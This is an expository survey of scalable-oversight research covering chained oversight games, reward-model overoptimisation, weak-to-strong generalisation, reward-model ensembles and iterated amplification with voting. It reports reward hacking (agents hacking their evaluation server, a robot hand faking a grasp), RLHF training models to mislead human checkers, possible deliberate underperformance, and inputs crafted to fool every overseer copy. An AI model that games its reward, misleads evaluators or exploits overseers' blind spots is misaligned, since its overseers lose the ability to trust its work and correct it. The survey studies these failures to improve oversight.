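Engels and colleagues note the 50% baseline for debate and write that random players almost never win the other games, which seems wrong for Mafia. In their version, one killer plays against five villagers, removes one each night, and wins once only one is left. If each day's vote eliminated a surviving player at random, the villagers would win 37.5% of games that open with a day and 47% of those that open with a night. The estimated 13.5% is well below both figures. Villagers can do worse than chance if the killer misleads them, and a chain of several games has a lower baseline than one game, but the 13.5% is not a measure of skill above a near-zero baseline.

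A different formula, from *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025), builds in a baseline of this kind. The paper studies a four-player version of Mafia in which a detective who knows the killer's identity tries to convince a villager. It models the log-odds that the killer wins as v × (m − d), where m is the killer's skill at deception, d is the detective's skill at disclosing the truth and v is the villager's skill at detection. If v is zero, each side wins half the time, however skilled the speakers are. The Elo formula has no such floor, and the overseer's chance goes to zero as the gap widens. The Mafia formula fits schemes like debate more naturally, because a debate judge also chooses between two speakers. Strangely, it also implies that a higher v helps the killer when the killer is the better speaker, because the villager responds more strongly to whichever speaker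 is more effective.

The four estimates also depend on extrapolation. The most and least capable models in the experiments were only 274 Arena points apart, so none of the games they played had a gap of 400. The calculation assumes that the fitted lines continue beyond the tested models and that no new plateau appears.

### Adversaries that follow instructions

Engels and colleagues prompted the AIs in these games to deceive, persuade or escape, rather than training them to beat an overseer. They acknowledge that training the AIs to behave adversarially would be more realistic, but they could not do this across the whole range because many of the models were proprietary.

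This matters most for the debate result. A flat line for debaters shows that models did not get better at misleading a judge on request as their general capabilities improved. It is weak evidence about debaters trained with rewards for winning, as the debate scheme proposes, because that training could raise the line or give it a slope.

The ratings also depend on how willing the models were to play. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames so often that the experimenters left it out. Other models may have played below their ability without refusing, and if the more capable ones had also received more safety training, the AI's measured slope would be too shallow. An AI with a real aim of its own would not hold back.

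### Arena ratings as a measure of ability

A vote for the better chat reply reflects many qualities, some of which have little to do with oversight. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 Arena comparisons and found that voters disagreed systematically by language, task and time. When they ranked models separately for each language family, the overall top five moved by 5 to 14 places on average. A single rating is therefore a rough guide to general ability, even for chat.

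Random error in the Arena ratings would tend to make every fitted slope too shallow. It could not easily explain why judges improved with general ability while debaters did not, because both fits use the same ratings for the same models. The difference between judges and debaters is therefore more trustworthy than the exact slopes, which the chain calculations depend on.

Individual models can also differ greatly from the overall trend. In Costa and Vicente's experiment, which covered ten models and 14,000 games, larger models had no uniform advantage. As the villager, the small model Grok 3 Mini identified the killer 85.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so 50.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. In the debates run by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as a judge fell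 from 85% before the debates to 79% after them, though the drop was not statistically significant at the 5% level. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Neither experiment replicates the 2025 games, but both suggest that developers should test the specific model they want to use as an overseer rather than infer its skill from a general ranking.

### Are the steps independent?

The formula pⁿ assumes that the result of one step does not affect the chances at the next. Engels and colleagues measured only single steps and warn that real steps may depend on one another in ways that compound or reduce errors.

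If every step is reliable, correlated failures do little harm. In the two-step chain where each overseer succeeds 91% of the time, both steps succeed 83% of the time if failures are independent, 91% if they always coincide, and 82% if they never coincide. The independent figure is near the bottom of this range.

A wrong estimate of p is more dangerous. Game ratings come from ready-made models, but the second overseer in a real chain is a model that the first has just approved. If the first overseer missed a flaw in the second, the second may be much worse at its job than its rating suggests. If the flaw cancels its 400-point advantage, its chance of success drops to 50%, and the chance for the whole chain drops from 83% to 45%.

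More layers of checking may not catch the flaw. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) analyses a stack of judges in which each one sees only what the previous judge passes on, and proves that later judges never get finer information than earlier ones. The proof applies if developers add a reviewer who reads only the first overseer's report, so that reviewer cannot recover evidence the report left out. It does not cover chained oversight, in which each overseer examines a new model directly.

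Developers would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of AI. The best result in the table's first case is a chain that succeeds 97.5% of the time. If one failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control at that success rate falls below half after 28 rounds. Engels and colleagues compare oversight with nuclear power, where US standards limit core damage in a reactor to less than once in 10,000 years. To fail only once in 10,000 plays of a game, an overseer would need a 1,600-point lead over the AI in that game.

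## Reward models under stronger optimisation and weaker evaluators

Reward modelling comes closer to training an AI to beat its overseer than the oversight games did, where the AIs had no such training. Developers train a policy to get the highest score it can from a fixed reward model, so training reinforces behaviour that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, whether or not anyone intended this.

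### From comparisons to a trained policy

An evaluator, usually a person, first reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. After collecting many such comparisons, developers fit a reward model r that gives every response a number. They usually assume that the evaluator prefers response A to response B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Elo formula in different units. A lead of one point means odds of about 2.7 to one.

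Developers then optimise against the reward model in one of two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n responses and the developers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

A larger n or a longer training run makes the optimisation stronger, which is the closest these experiments come to scaling up. Relative scale changes when developers enlarge the policy but keep the same reward model, or when the policy becomes more capable than the people who make the comparisons. Scaling down covers reward models that have too few parameters or too little data.

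Researchers measure how far optimisation has moved a policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that used to be unlikely. For best-of-n, the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms, which gives 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. At a divergence of 10, a policy could always give a response that it used to give once in 22,000 tries.

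### The rise and fall of the gold score

When developers optimise an imperfect score for too long, true quality starts to fall while the score keeps rising. This is reward overoptimisation, and measuring it with human evaluators would take a huge number of judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. Then they optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

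The gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score over the initial policy:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The coefficient a describes the gain per unit of distance before the proxy's errors matter much, and b describes how fast those errors reduce that gain. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by experimenting with their own data, so a good fit alone would prove little. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

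The gain peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, a − 2bd = 0, so the peak is at d = a/2b and its height is a²/4b. (One figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/2b, the peak's location, as the maximum score.) The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, twice the peak's distance. For reinforcement learning, the derivative is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and its height is b exp(a/b − 1). The gain returns to zero at d = exp(a/b).

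The table works through the best-of-n formula with a = 1 and two values of b. These coefficients are illustrative.

| Responses (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain if b = 0.4 | Gain if b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 0.00 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | −0.84 | 1.16 |

With b = 0.4, developers get the best results by picking from 12 responses. Picking from 1,400 is no better than taking the policy's first response, and picking from 60,000 is much worse. Halving b raises the best number of responses to 1,400. In the experiments, b fell smoothly as the proxy reward model got larger, so developers could optimise more against a larger proxy before results got worse, but results still peaked for every proxy.

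For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of 20, with a gain of 1.8. Small errors in the coefficients can move the peak considerably. If b were really 0.44, it would be at a KL divergence of 13. Developers who continued to 20 would lose only about 3% of the best possible gain, because the curve is flat near its top, but they would lose more if they went further.

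One prompt in the paper is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 responses, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the highest-scoring response was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with about four times the sponge's proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Single prompts don't follow the average curve closely, and here even the gold model scored the pothole, a wrong answer, above the sponge. The experiment measures how far a proxy differs from a larger reward model, which itself differs from what people want.

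Random noise in the proxy score cannot explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score rises on average by half as much as the proxy score, however strong the optimisation. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model that learns this rule will keep rewarding length even when longer answers are no longer better.

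None of this covers a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do that, and they warn that the formulas may break down for models that can. This limits what developers can learn from the curves about scaling up. Limiting KL divergence would not necessarily help, because a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a policy's behaviour while adding little divergence. Many developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward during training. In these experiments the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the result may depend on the training settings.

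Developers can also collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance into k rounds would add b × d × log k to the gold score. In the reinforcement learning example, four rounds would add about 2.5 to the gain of 1.8. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. For that to hold with human evaluators, people would have to judge the later responses as reliably as the earlier ones.

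### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons, but found no clean rule for its effect on a and b. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. They conclude that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence.

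The theory treats optimisation as choosing the best of many random draws. Suppose the gold rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m draws is on average about σ√(2 log m) above the mean when m is large. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and only a fraction p of these are suitable answers to any one prompt. The comparisons provide no information about other responses, so the gain they can support is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). A divergence of K also limits the gain to at most σ√(2K). The lower of the two limits applies, and Aouad and colleagues prove that well-chosen comparisons can achieve a gain within a constant factor of it.

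Because of the logarithm, adding data helps only slowly. Doubling the limit set by the data requires raising the number of relevant comparisons to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues recommend that developers let K grow in line with log(pM). Since the divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1, ten times as many relevant comparisons would justify a search about ten times as large.

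Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M, the number of comparisons, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the value of n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M itself 57.1%. For the larger proxies trained on clean labels, √(log M) did significantly better than log M. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fits for √(log M) fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The choice between them matters for extrapolation because, from 300,000 to 300 million comparisons, √(log M) rises by 24% and log M by 55%.

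The 2026 formula is compatible with the older best-of-n curve, whose peak has a height of a/2 times its distance. If a does not depend on the data and the distance grows as √(log M), the height also grows as √(log M). The new formula adds a way to set the optimisation budget from the amount of data, but it describes only the best achievable result, not how steeply quality falls past that peak.

The ideal proxy in the proofs gives each response its expected gold reward given the comparisons. A policy that optimises this proxy therefore earns, on average, the gold reward the proxy predicts, so further optimisation can stop improving quality but never reduces it. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must come from real reward models falling short of this ideal, and a formula for peak gains does not measure that shortfall. The 2026 experiments also used only best-of-n and a reweighting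 of sampled responses that imitates reinforcement learning, without training a policy or using preferences from humans.

### A larger policy against the same reward model

Gao and colleagues tested whether a more capable policy finds a reward model's errors sooner. They kept a proxy reward model of 12 million parameters and enlarged the policy from 1.2 billion parameters to 6 billion. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less from optimisation. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. A proxy of 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

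They found this surprising and suggest that larger policies do not optimise harder against the reward model. They add in a footnote that the larger policy had moved less far after the same number of training steps. The main caveat is that they tried only two policy sizes, and they say a fuller study might reveal trends they missed.

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a verifier model checks each response against a list of criteria, and the policy earns reward for every criterion the verifier accepts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical prompts with the same weak verifier, and compared its verdicts with those of a reference panel. The panel gave the larger policies higher rewards. The verifier was exploitable at every size, and the share of its newly accepted criteria that the panel rejected grew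 at a similar rate during training. The damage was small, however. The weak verifier's scores favoured the final version of each policy, and the panel's reward for that version was between 0.45% and 1.81% below the best it would have given any version.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) reports less reassuring results. The study trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. At each step, a 4-billion-parameter judge model picked the better of two new stories, and a larger gold model rated the results. When the judge reasoned in writing before its verdict, the gold model's ratings peaked at around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter one. The two smallest policies were still near their best when the recorded run ended at about step 460. When the judge gave only a verdict,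 larger policies got better ratings and showed no such early decline.

Larger policies may have exploited the reasoning judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues do not claim to have shown this. The result doesn't directly contradict Gao's, because it is measured in training steps instead of KL divergence. If a larger policy moves further in each step, it could peak after fewer steps but at the same KL divergence. The 8-billion-parameter policy also reached the highest peak. Developers who know when to stop training would still prefer it, but they would have less time to notice the decline.

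The evidence that capability can matter is clearer outside language models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) cites examples from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) of environments where more capable policies exploited a flawed reward and weaker ones did not. So a reward model that one policy did not exploit may still be exploited by a more capable one, even though enlarging the policy had little effect in two of the three language-model experiments. The largest policy in any of those experiments had 32 billion parameters.

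### Reward models that learn from a weaker evaluator

In all these experiments, the gold model was larger than the proxies trained on its labels. When people have to judge responses that are too difficult for them, a capable reward model must instead learn from a less capable evaluator. It could either copy the evaluator's mistakes or use its own knowledge to judge more accurately.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this with models in place of people. They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a large model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, to find its ceiling. They call it weak-to-strong generalisation when the large student outperforms its small teacher. They measure it by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

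PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 62% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 2/20, or 0.1. A student that copies its teacher perfectly has a PGR of zero.

Students almost always beat their teachers, but the margin varied widely by task. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10%, and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

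Part of the problem is that students learn their teacher's mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on the reward-modelling data often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points, but identifying the peak requires correct labels, which developers would not have. Training the student to rely more on its own confident predictions raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap. A chain of intermediate models, each teaching the next, helped on chess puzzles but not on reward modelling. Dividing chained oversight into smaller steps therefore may not help when even small steps recover little of the performance gap.

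The experiment leaves out some of the difficulty because Burns and colleagues measured the reward models' accuracy without training a policy against them, so there was no optimisation pressure. They also point out that future models will know human behaviour well and may imitate human errors more easily than these students imitated a small model's. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors, which is encouraging if the same holds for human errors.

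In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a much better result. Two people first spent seven days improving on earlier methods, with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion, and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat dataset. A group of AI agents then reached 0.97 in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the agents were nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 with access to a server that evaluated their methods. Its headline also says that the results "vanished in production".

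Anthropic also found that the agents hacked their reward in ways the researchers had not anticipated. PGR can only be computed with correct labels, so a server that reports it gives feedback that nobody would have when supervising a superhuman model. The agents showed that a method for this pair of models exists, but not that developers could have recognised it from weak labels alone. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) raises a related doubt by testing how reward models trained by weaker ones perform after a shift in preferences. Its title indicates that improvements on familiar data can fail to carry over.

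Optimisation can also make human evaluators less reliable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The training did not make the model more accurate, but it led people to accept wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems. This happened even though nobody had asked the model to deceive them. The evaluators might have caught more errors with more time, but developers who collect comparisons at scale also have to limit the time spent on each.

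The gold-model experiments cannot show this effect, because the gold model's scores are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

More comparisons do not fix a systematic error of this kind. If evaluators choose at random a quarter of the time, the better response still wins most comparisons, and with enough data the reward model will rank it higher. But suppose they prefer a convincing wrong answer to a plain right one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the wrong answer's fitted reward is then higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and further comparisons only make that estimate more precise. Developers would need better evaluators. Recursive reward modelling aims to provide them by having earlier models help people judge later ones.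 The 2026 experiments that compare debate with a single AI judge as a source of reward have the same aim.

### Too few parameters or too little data

A reward model can also be too weak to be useful. Gao and colleagues trained two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, found that they were barely more accurate than guessing, and left them out of the fits. Proxies of every size also stayed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

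Repeating the same data barely helped. Random guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. The loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes through the same comparisons, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons. Larger proxies did not need noticeably less data to cross the threshold, but according to a footnote, this contradicts other internal findings and may be an artefact of the set-up.

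Under best-of-n, a reward model that only guesses picks a response at random, so the result is on average as good as the policy's first response. A reward model that has learned one crude rule is more dangerous, because the policy can follow the rule to an extreme. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, which the policy could then exploit. The paper proposes giving the reward model information about the policy's internal state during training, so that the reward model adapts as the policy changes.

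The number of comparisons is also a poor guide to a reward model's quality if few of them are relevant to the responses it will score. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on the same distribution. Two of the datasets had fairly large differences in reward between the paired responses, but they produced worse reward models than a third because their comparisons had little connection to those in the test. The fraction p in the 2026 formula plays a similar role to this connection, since comparisons help only if they involve responses relevant to the new prompt.

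Raychev and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out comparisons can mislead developers who treat it as the lower bound they need. Their reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than their verdict-only judges did at every size, but training with the verdict-only judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. In a separate test, training with a reasoning judge that had 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than training with a later version of the same judge that had 82.3%.

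These rankings depend on a gold model that also gave only verdicts, so it may have favoured judges of the same type. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those produced using verdict-only judges 42 times, close to an even split. Highly rated policies could also have obvious faults. In one setting, 94% of the best-rated policy's stories began with the same line.

A larger judge usually helped. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, verdict-only judges with 4, 8 and 14 billion led to peak gold ratings of 1488, 1549 and 1719. Ratings kept improving even when the judge was larger than the policy, so a judge of the same size was not enough for the best results. But among reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

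### Ensembles and shared errors

Training a much larger reward model is expensive. Developers can instead train several small ones and distrust any response whose scores vary widely across them. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

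Suppose all five models give an honest response a score of 2. A flawed response gets 1 from four of them and 7 from the fifth, which has a blind spot. The flawed response wins on mean score, 2.2 to 2, but loses on lowest score, 1 to 2. It also loses if the combined score is the mean minus 0.5 times the variance. Its variance is 5.76, so it scores −0.68, while the honest response still scores 2.

The experiments used a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. In the main best-of-n tests, neither the lowest score nor the variance penalty caused overoptimisation with up to 12,500 responses, even when Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels. The plain mean did overoptimise with the flipped labels. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A single reward model needed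 a penalty twenty times larger, which noticeably reduced performance. The ensembles also helped at each proxy size, so developers can combine them with larger reward models.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five different pretraining runs. The reward models had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test data but often disagreed about the responses that optimisation favoured, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs. Ensembles drawn from different runs worked best. On a summarisation task, responses chosen by such an ensemble beat those of the initial policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single model.

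But every member shared some errors. Policies trained to be helpful began to write lists in about half of their answers, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became short and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. The ensemble prevented none of this because all its members scored these habits highly. In the five-model example, a flawed response that gets 7 from every model wins under all three rules.

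The earlier calculation about plans and verifiers shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose each of the five reward models overrates 0.1% of responses. If their errors were independent, all five would overrate the same response about once in 10¹⁵ responses. If a tenth of each model's errors are common to all five, they all overrate the same response 0.01% of the time, and the ensemble tolerates a search only ten times larger than a single model does.

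Later work has looked for ensembles that need less computation or are more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that share most of their parameters, average the parameters of several reward models, or route different prompts to different specialised parts. Greater variety can reduce errors that come from the reward models themselves. The lists seem to result from such an error, since they were about as common among rejected answers as among preferred ones. Variety helps less with errors in the comparisons. If evaluators consistently prefer a convincing wrong answer, every model that learns accurately from their comparisons will rank it higher, and there will be no disagreement for the ensemble to penalise.

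## Amplification: overseers built from earlier models

When evaluators make consistent mistakes, developers need a better evaluator. Iterated amplification builds one from copies of the model in training. Christiano and colleagues designed it for tasks "beyond human scale", which a single person can neither do nor judge well, such as planning a city's transit system.

### How the loop works

In each round, a human expert, H, asks copies of the model in training, X, a fixed number of subquestions and uses the replies to answer the original question. H reads each reply before writing the next subquestion. In the distillation step, developers train X to give H's answer without the subquestions.

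For the transit system, H might ask which of two designs would be more useful, which would cost more and what could go wrong with each. H then decides how much each factor matters. Nobody gives X a separate definition of a good design, so X has to learn H's values from how H splits questions and combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues want X to learn the goal while it learns to be competent.

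X starts out answering at random, so the first questions it learns are those that H can answer alone. H can then delegate these to X and work on slightly harder questions, which X learns next. If H always asks three subquestions, each completed round adds a level to the tree of people that X imitates. After ten levels, the tree has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 people at the bottom. Nobody has to assemble all these people, because answering one question takes only one person and three copies of X.

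Even this would take a lot of human time, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate H's part and use it to produce the answers that X learns from.

The scheme's structure is meant to keep the capability gap small. At every point in training, X learns from a team that is "modestly smarter" than X alone. The team's members are copies of X, so when X catches up, the team improves too, and both numbers in the earlier pair notation rise together.

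A team that is slightly better than X at answering questions may still fail to spot a fault in X. The argument about adjacent training updates had the same weakness. The calculation of the optimal number of oversight steps also does not directly apply, since X imitates the team here instead of trying to beat it.

### Gains and losses in each round

The team has to answer better than a single copy of X, but it can be very inefficient. Christiano and colleagues give the example of ten agents that together do 10% better than one, which would still be enough to train on. How much X improves then depends on how much of that gain is kept in distillation.

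Suppose the team is always 10% more capable than X. If distillation keeps the whole gain, X is 117 times as capable after 50 rounds. If each distillation loses 5% of the team's capability, X ends up only 9 times as capable. If it loses 10%, each round leaves X at 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of its previous level, and after 50 rounds X has lost about 40% of its capability. These numbers are invented, but they show that when each round adds only a little capability, small losses in distillation can cancel the gain.

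Distillation also discards the tree of subquestions. X learns to produce the team's answers, possibly through shortcuts unrelated to how H split the question. This makes X faster, but an overseer can no longer check an answer by reading the subanswers behind it. A shortcut might work on the training questions and fail elsewhere, and then the next team would inherit the fault. Developers also have to train X on every kind of subquestion that H might ask, or the copies of X will face kinds of questions they haven't learned to answer.

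The first overseer has to be good enough to start the process. H must find useful ways to split hard questions and notice when replies are nonsense, as many are at the beginning, but doesn't need to know the answers to the hard questions.

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic tasks, with a short program in place of H. In one task, a fixed rule shuffles 64 items, and X must work out where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. The program splits a question about 12 shuffles into one about the first six and one about the next six. In another task, X must find the length of the shortest path through a network. When replies were inconsistent or inconclusive, the program returned a question mark instead of a guess, a simple way to fail gracefully.

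X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program that split the questions.

Accuracy dropped slightly from one level of the tree to the next, because the team needed several of X's answers to be right at once. The errors did not get out of control, but even the hardest shuffling questions needed only five levels. These experiments tested only capability. The program always split questions sensibly, the researchers knew the correct answers, and X had no conflicting aim that training might have failed to remove. Christiano and colleagues say the results are not evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

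### When every answer has to be right

Weaker copies of X make more mistakes, and a large tree has more places where a mistake can affect the result. In the earlier example, a predictor of humans needed 100 predictions to all be right. With an independent 1% chance of error on each, it succeeded 37% of the time. A team that needs 1,000 such answers to all be right almost never succeeds.

Developers can ask several copies the same question and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability p, a vote of three is wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. For p = 1%, this is about 0.03%. A vote of five lowers it to about 0.001%.

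| Answers needed | One copy per answer | Votes of three | Votes of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 74% | 99% |
| 10,000 | almost 0% | 5% | 91% |

Voting on a yes-or-no question makes errors more likely if copies are usually wrong. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time, a vote of three is wrong 65% of the time, and a vote of five 68%. Amplification is therefore not robust to scaling down to the point where copies are usually wrong, however many of them vote. On questions with many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes, but only if no wrong answer is more common.

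Paul Christiano calls the general remedy reliability amplification, which combines several copies of an agent that rarely fails into one that fails much more rarely. Simple voting triples the computation and reduces a small error rate ε to around a constant times ε². Christiano's version has the copies vote on whether they approve of a proposed answer. This suits open-ended questions, where two good answers seldom match word for word. It could also protect against rare cases in which a copy stops trying to do what H wants. A single answer from such a copy might otherwise mislead every level above it.

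Error rates can be far above 1%, even when a model splits a problem into steps. EleutherAI, a research group, tested the language model GPT-3 on nested arithmetic problems. When the model worked in steps, its accuracy was 66% with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three, compared with 15%, 4% and 2% when it answered directly.

Shared errors limit voting, as they limited ensembles of reward models. Suppose the error rate is still 1%, but a tenth of the errors come from questions that every copy gets wrong. Voting cannot correct these errors, which affect one question in a thousand. For 1,000 answers, they lower the chance of getting everything right from 74% to 29% with votes of three, and from 99% to 37% with votes of five. Even a million copies could not raise the chance above 37%, because 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37.

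### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where a single mistake makes the whole attempt fail. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

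The researchers gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model. The prompt contained the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The system kept asking until one reply was k votes ahead of every other. If a reply is right with probability p, which must be above 0.5, and there is only one wrong alternative, the right reply wins with probability

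1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If p is 99.9%, requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error, and a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly.

This rule is also more efficient than a fixed majority. At an error rate of 1%, a majority vote of three is wrong about once in 3,400 questions. Waiting for a lead of three is wrong about once in a million and takes 3.06 votes on average, because the system collects extra votes only when the replies disagree.

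Shared errors appeared even in this uniform task. A few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds to settle. If the errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. Both were wrong much more often when the researchers accepted very long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. They reduced shared errors by discarding such replies, on the theory that a rambling or malformed answer shows the model is confused.

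A weak model can support a very large tree if it is usually right at each step, its errors are mostly independent, and the steps are small. If each call covers m moves, the expected cost grows exponentially in m, because long sequences of moves rarely match across replies.

But the researchers had already supplied the strategy, which H has to provide in amplification. They report promising preliminary results from a version in which models split multiplication problems themselves. They also suggest that giving models narrow jobs would make them easier to audit and less able to collude. The main experiment counted only correct moves, so it tested capability, and the safety benefits remain a hypothesis.

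### Inputs that fool every copy

Shared errors become more dangerous when the scheme is scaled up, because a stronger search is more likely to find them. Suppose H wants to know whether an investment plan is sound, and the plan contains a passage that convinces any copy of X that nothing is wrong. H asks five copies to examine different aspects of the plan, and the passage convinces all five. Any further copies they consult read the same passage and agree. The error passes up the tree to H as a unanimous answer, and the next version of X learns from it.

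Reliability amplification deals with an agent that can fail at random on any input. Christiano calls the corresponding problem security amplification when the agent always fails on certain inputs that are hard to find. The goal is to use this agent to build one for which such inputs are far harder to find.

His approach divides the input as well as the work, so that no copy reads all of it. A copy might see one short message and then ask other copies about the parts it needs. Developers could test a copy on every possible 20-bit message, because there are only about a million, but they could not do the same for 1,000-bit messages, of which there are more than 10³⁰⁰. An attacker who needs a long, persuasive passage to fool a copy could not deliver it in one piece.

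The protection is incomplete because the copies still read one another's replies, and messages that are harmless individually can be misleading together. Limiting what each copy can read may also remove context it needs to answer well.

### People working on small pieces

Ought (2018), a research organisation, studied how well people can work under such limits. Its researchers use the term factored cognition for solving a hard problem by dividing it among people who each see only a small part. Owain Evans, a researcher on the project, describes the later trials as a way to learn, with human participants and no machine learning, whether amplification and debate are viable.

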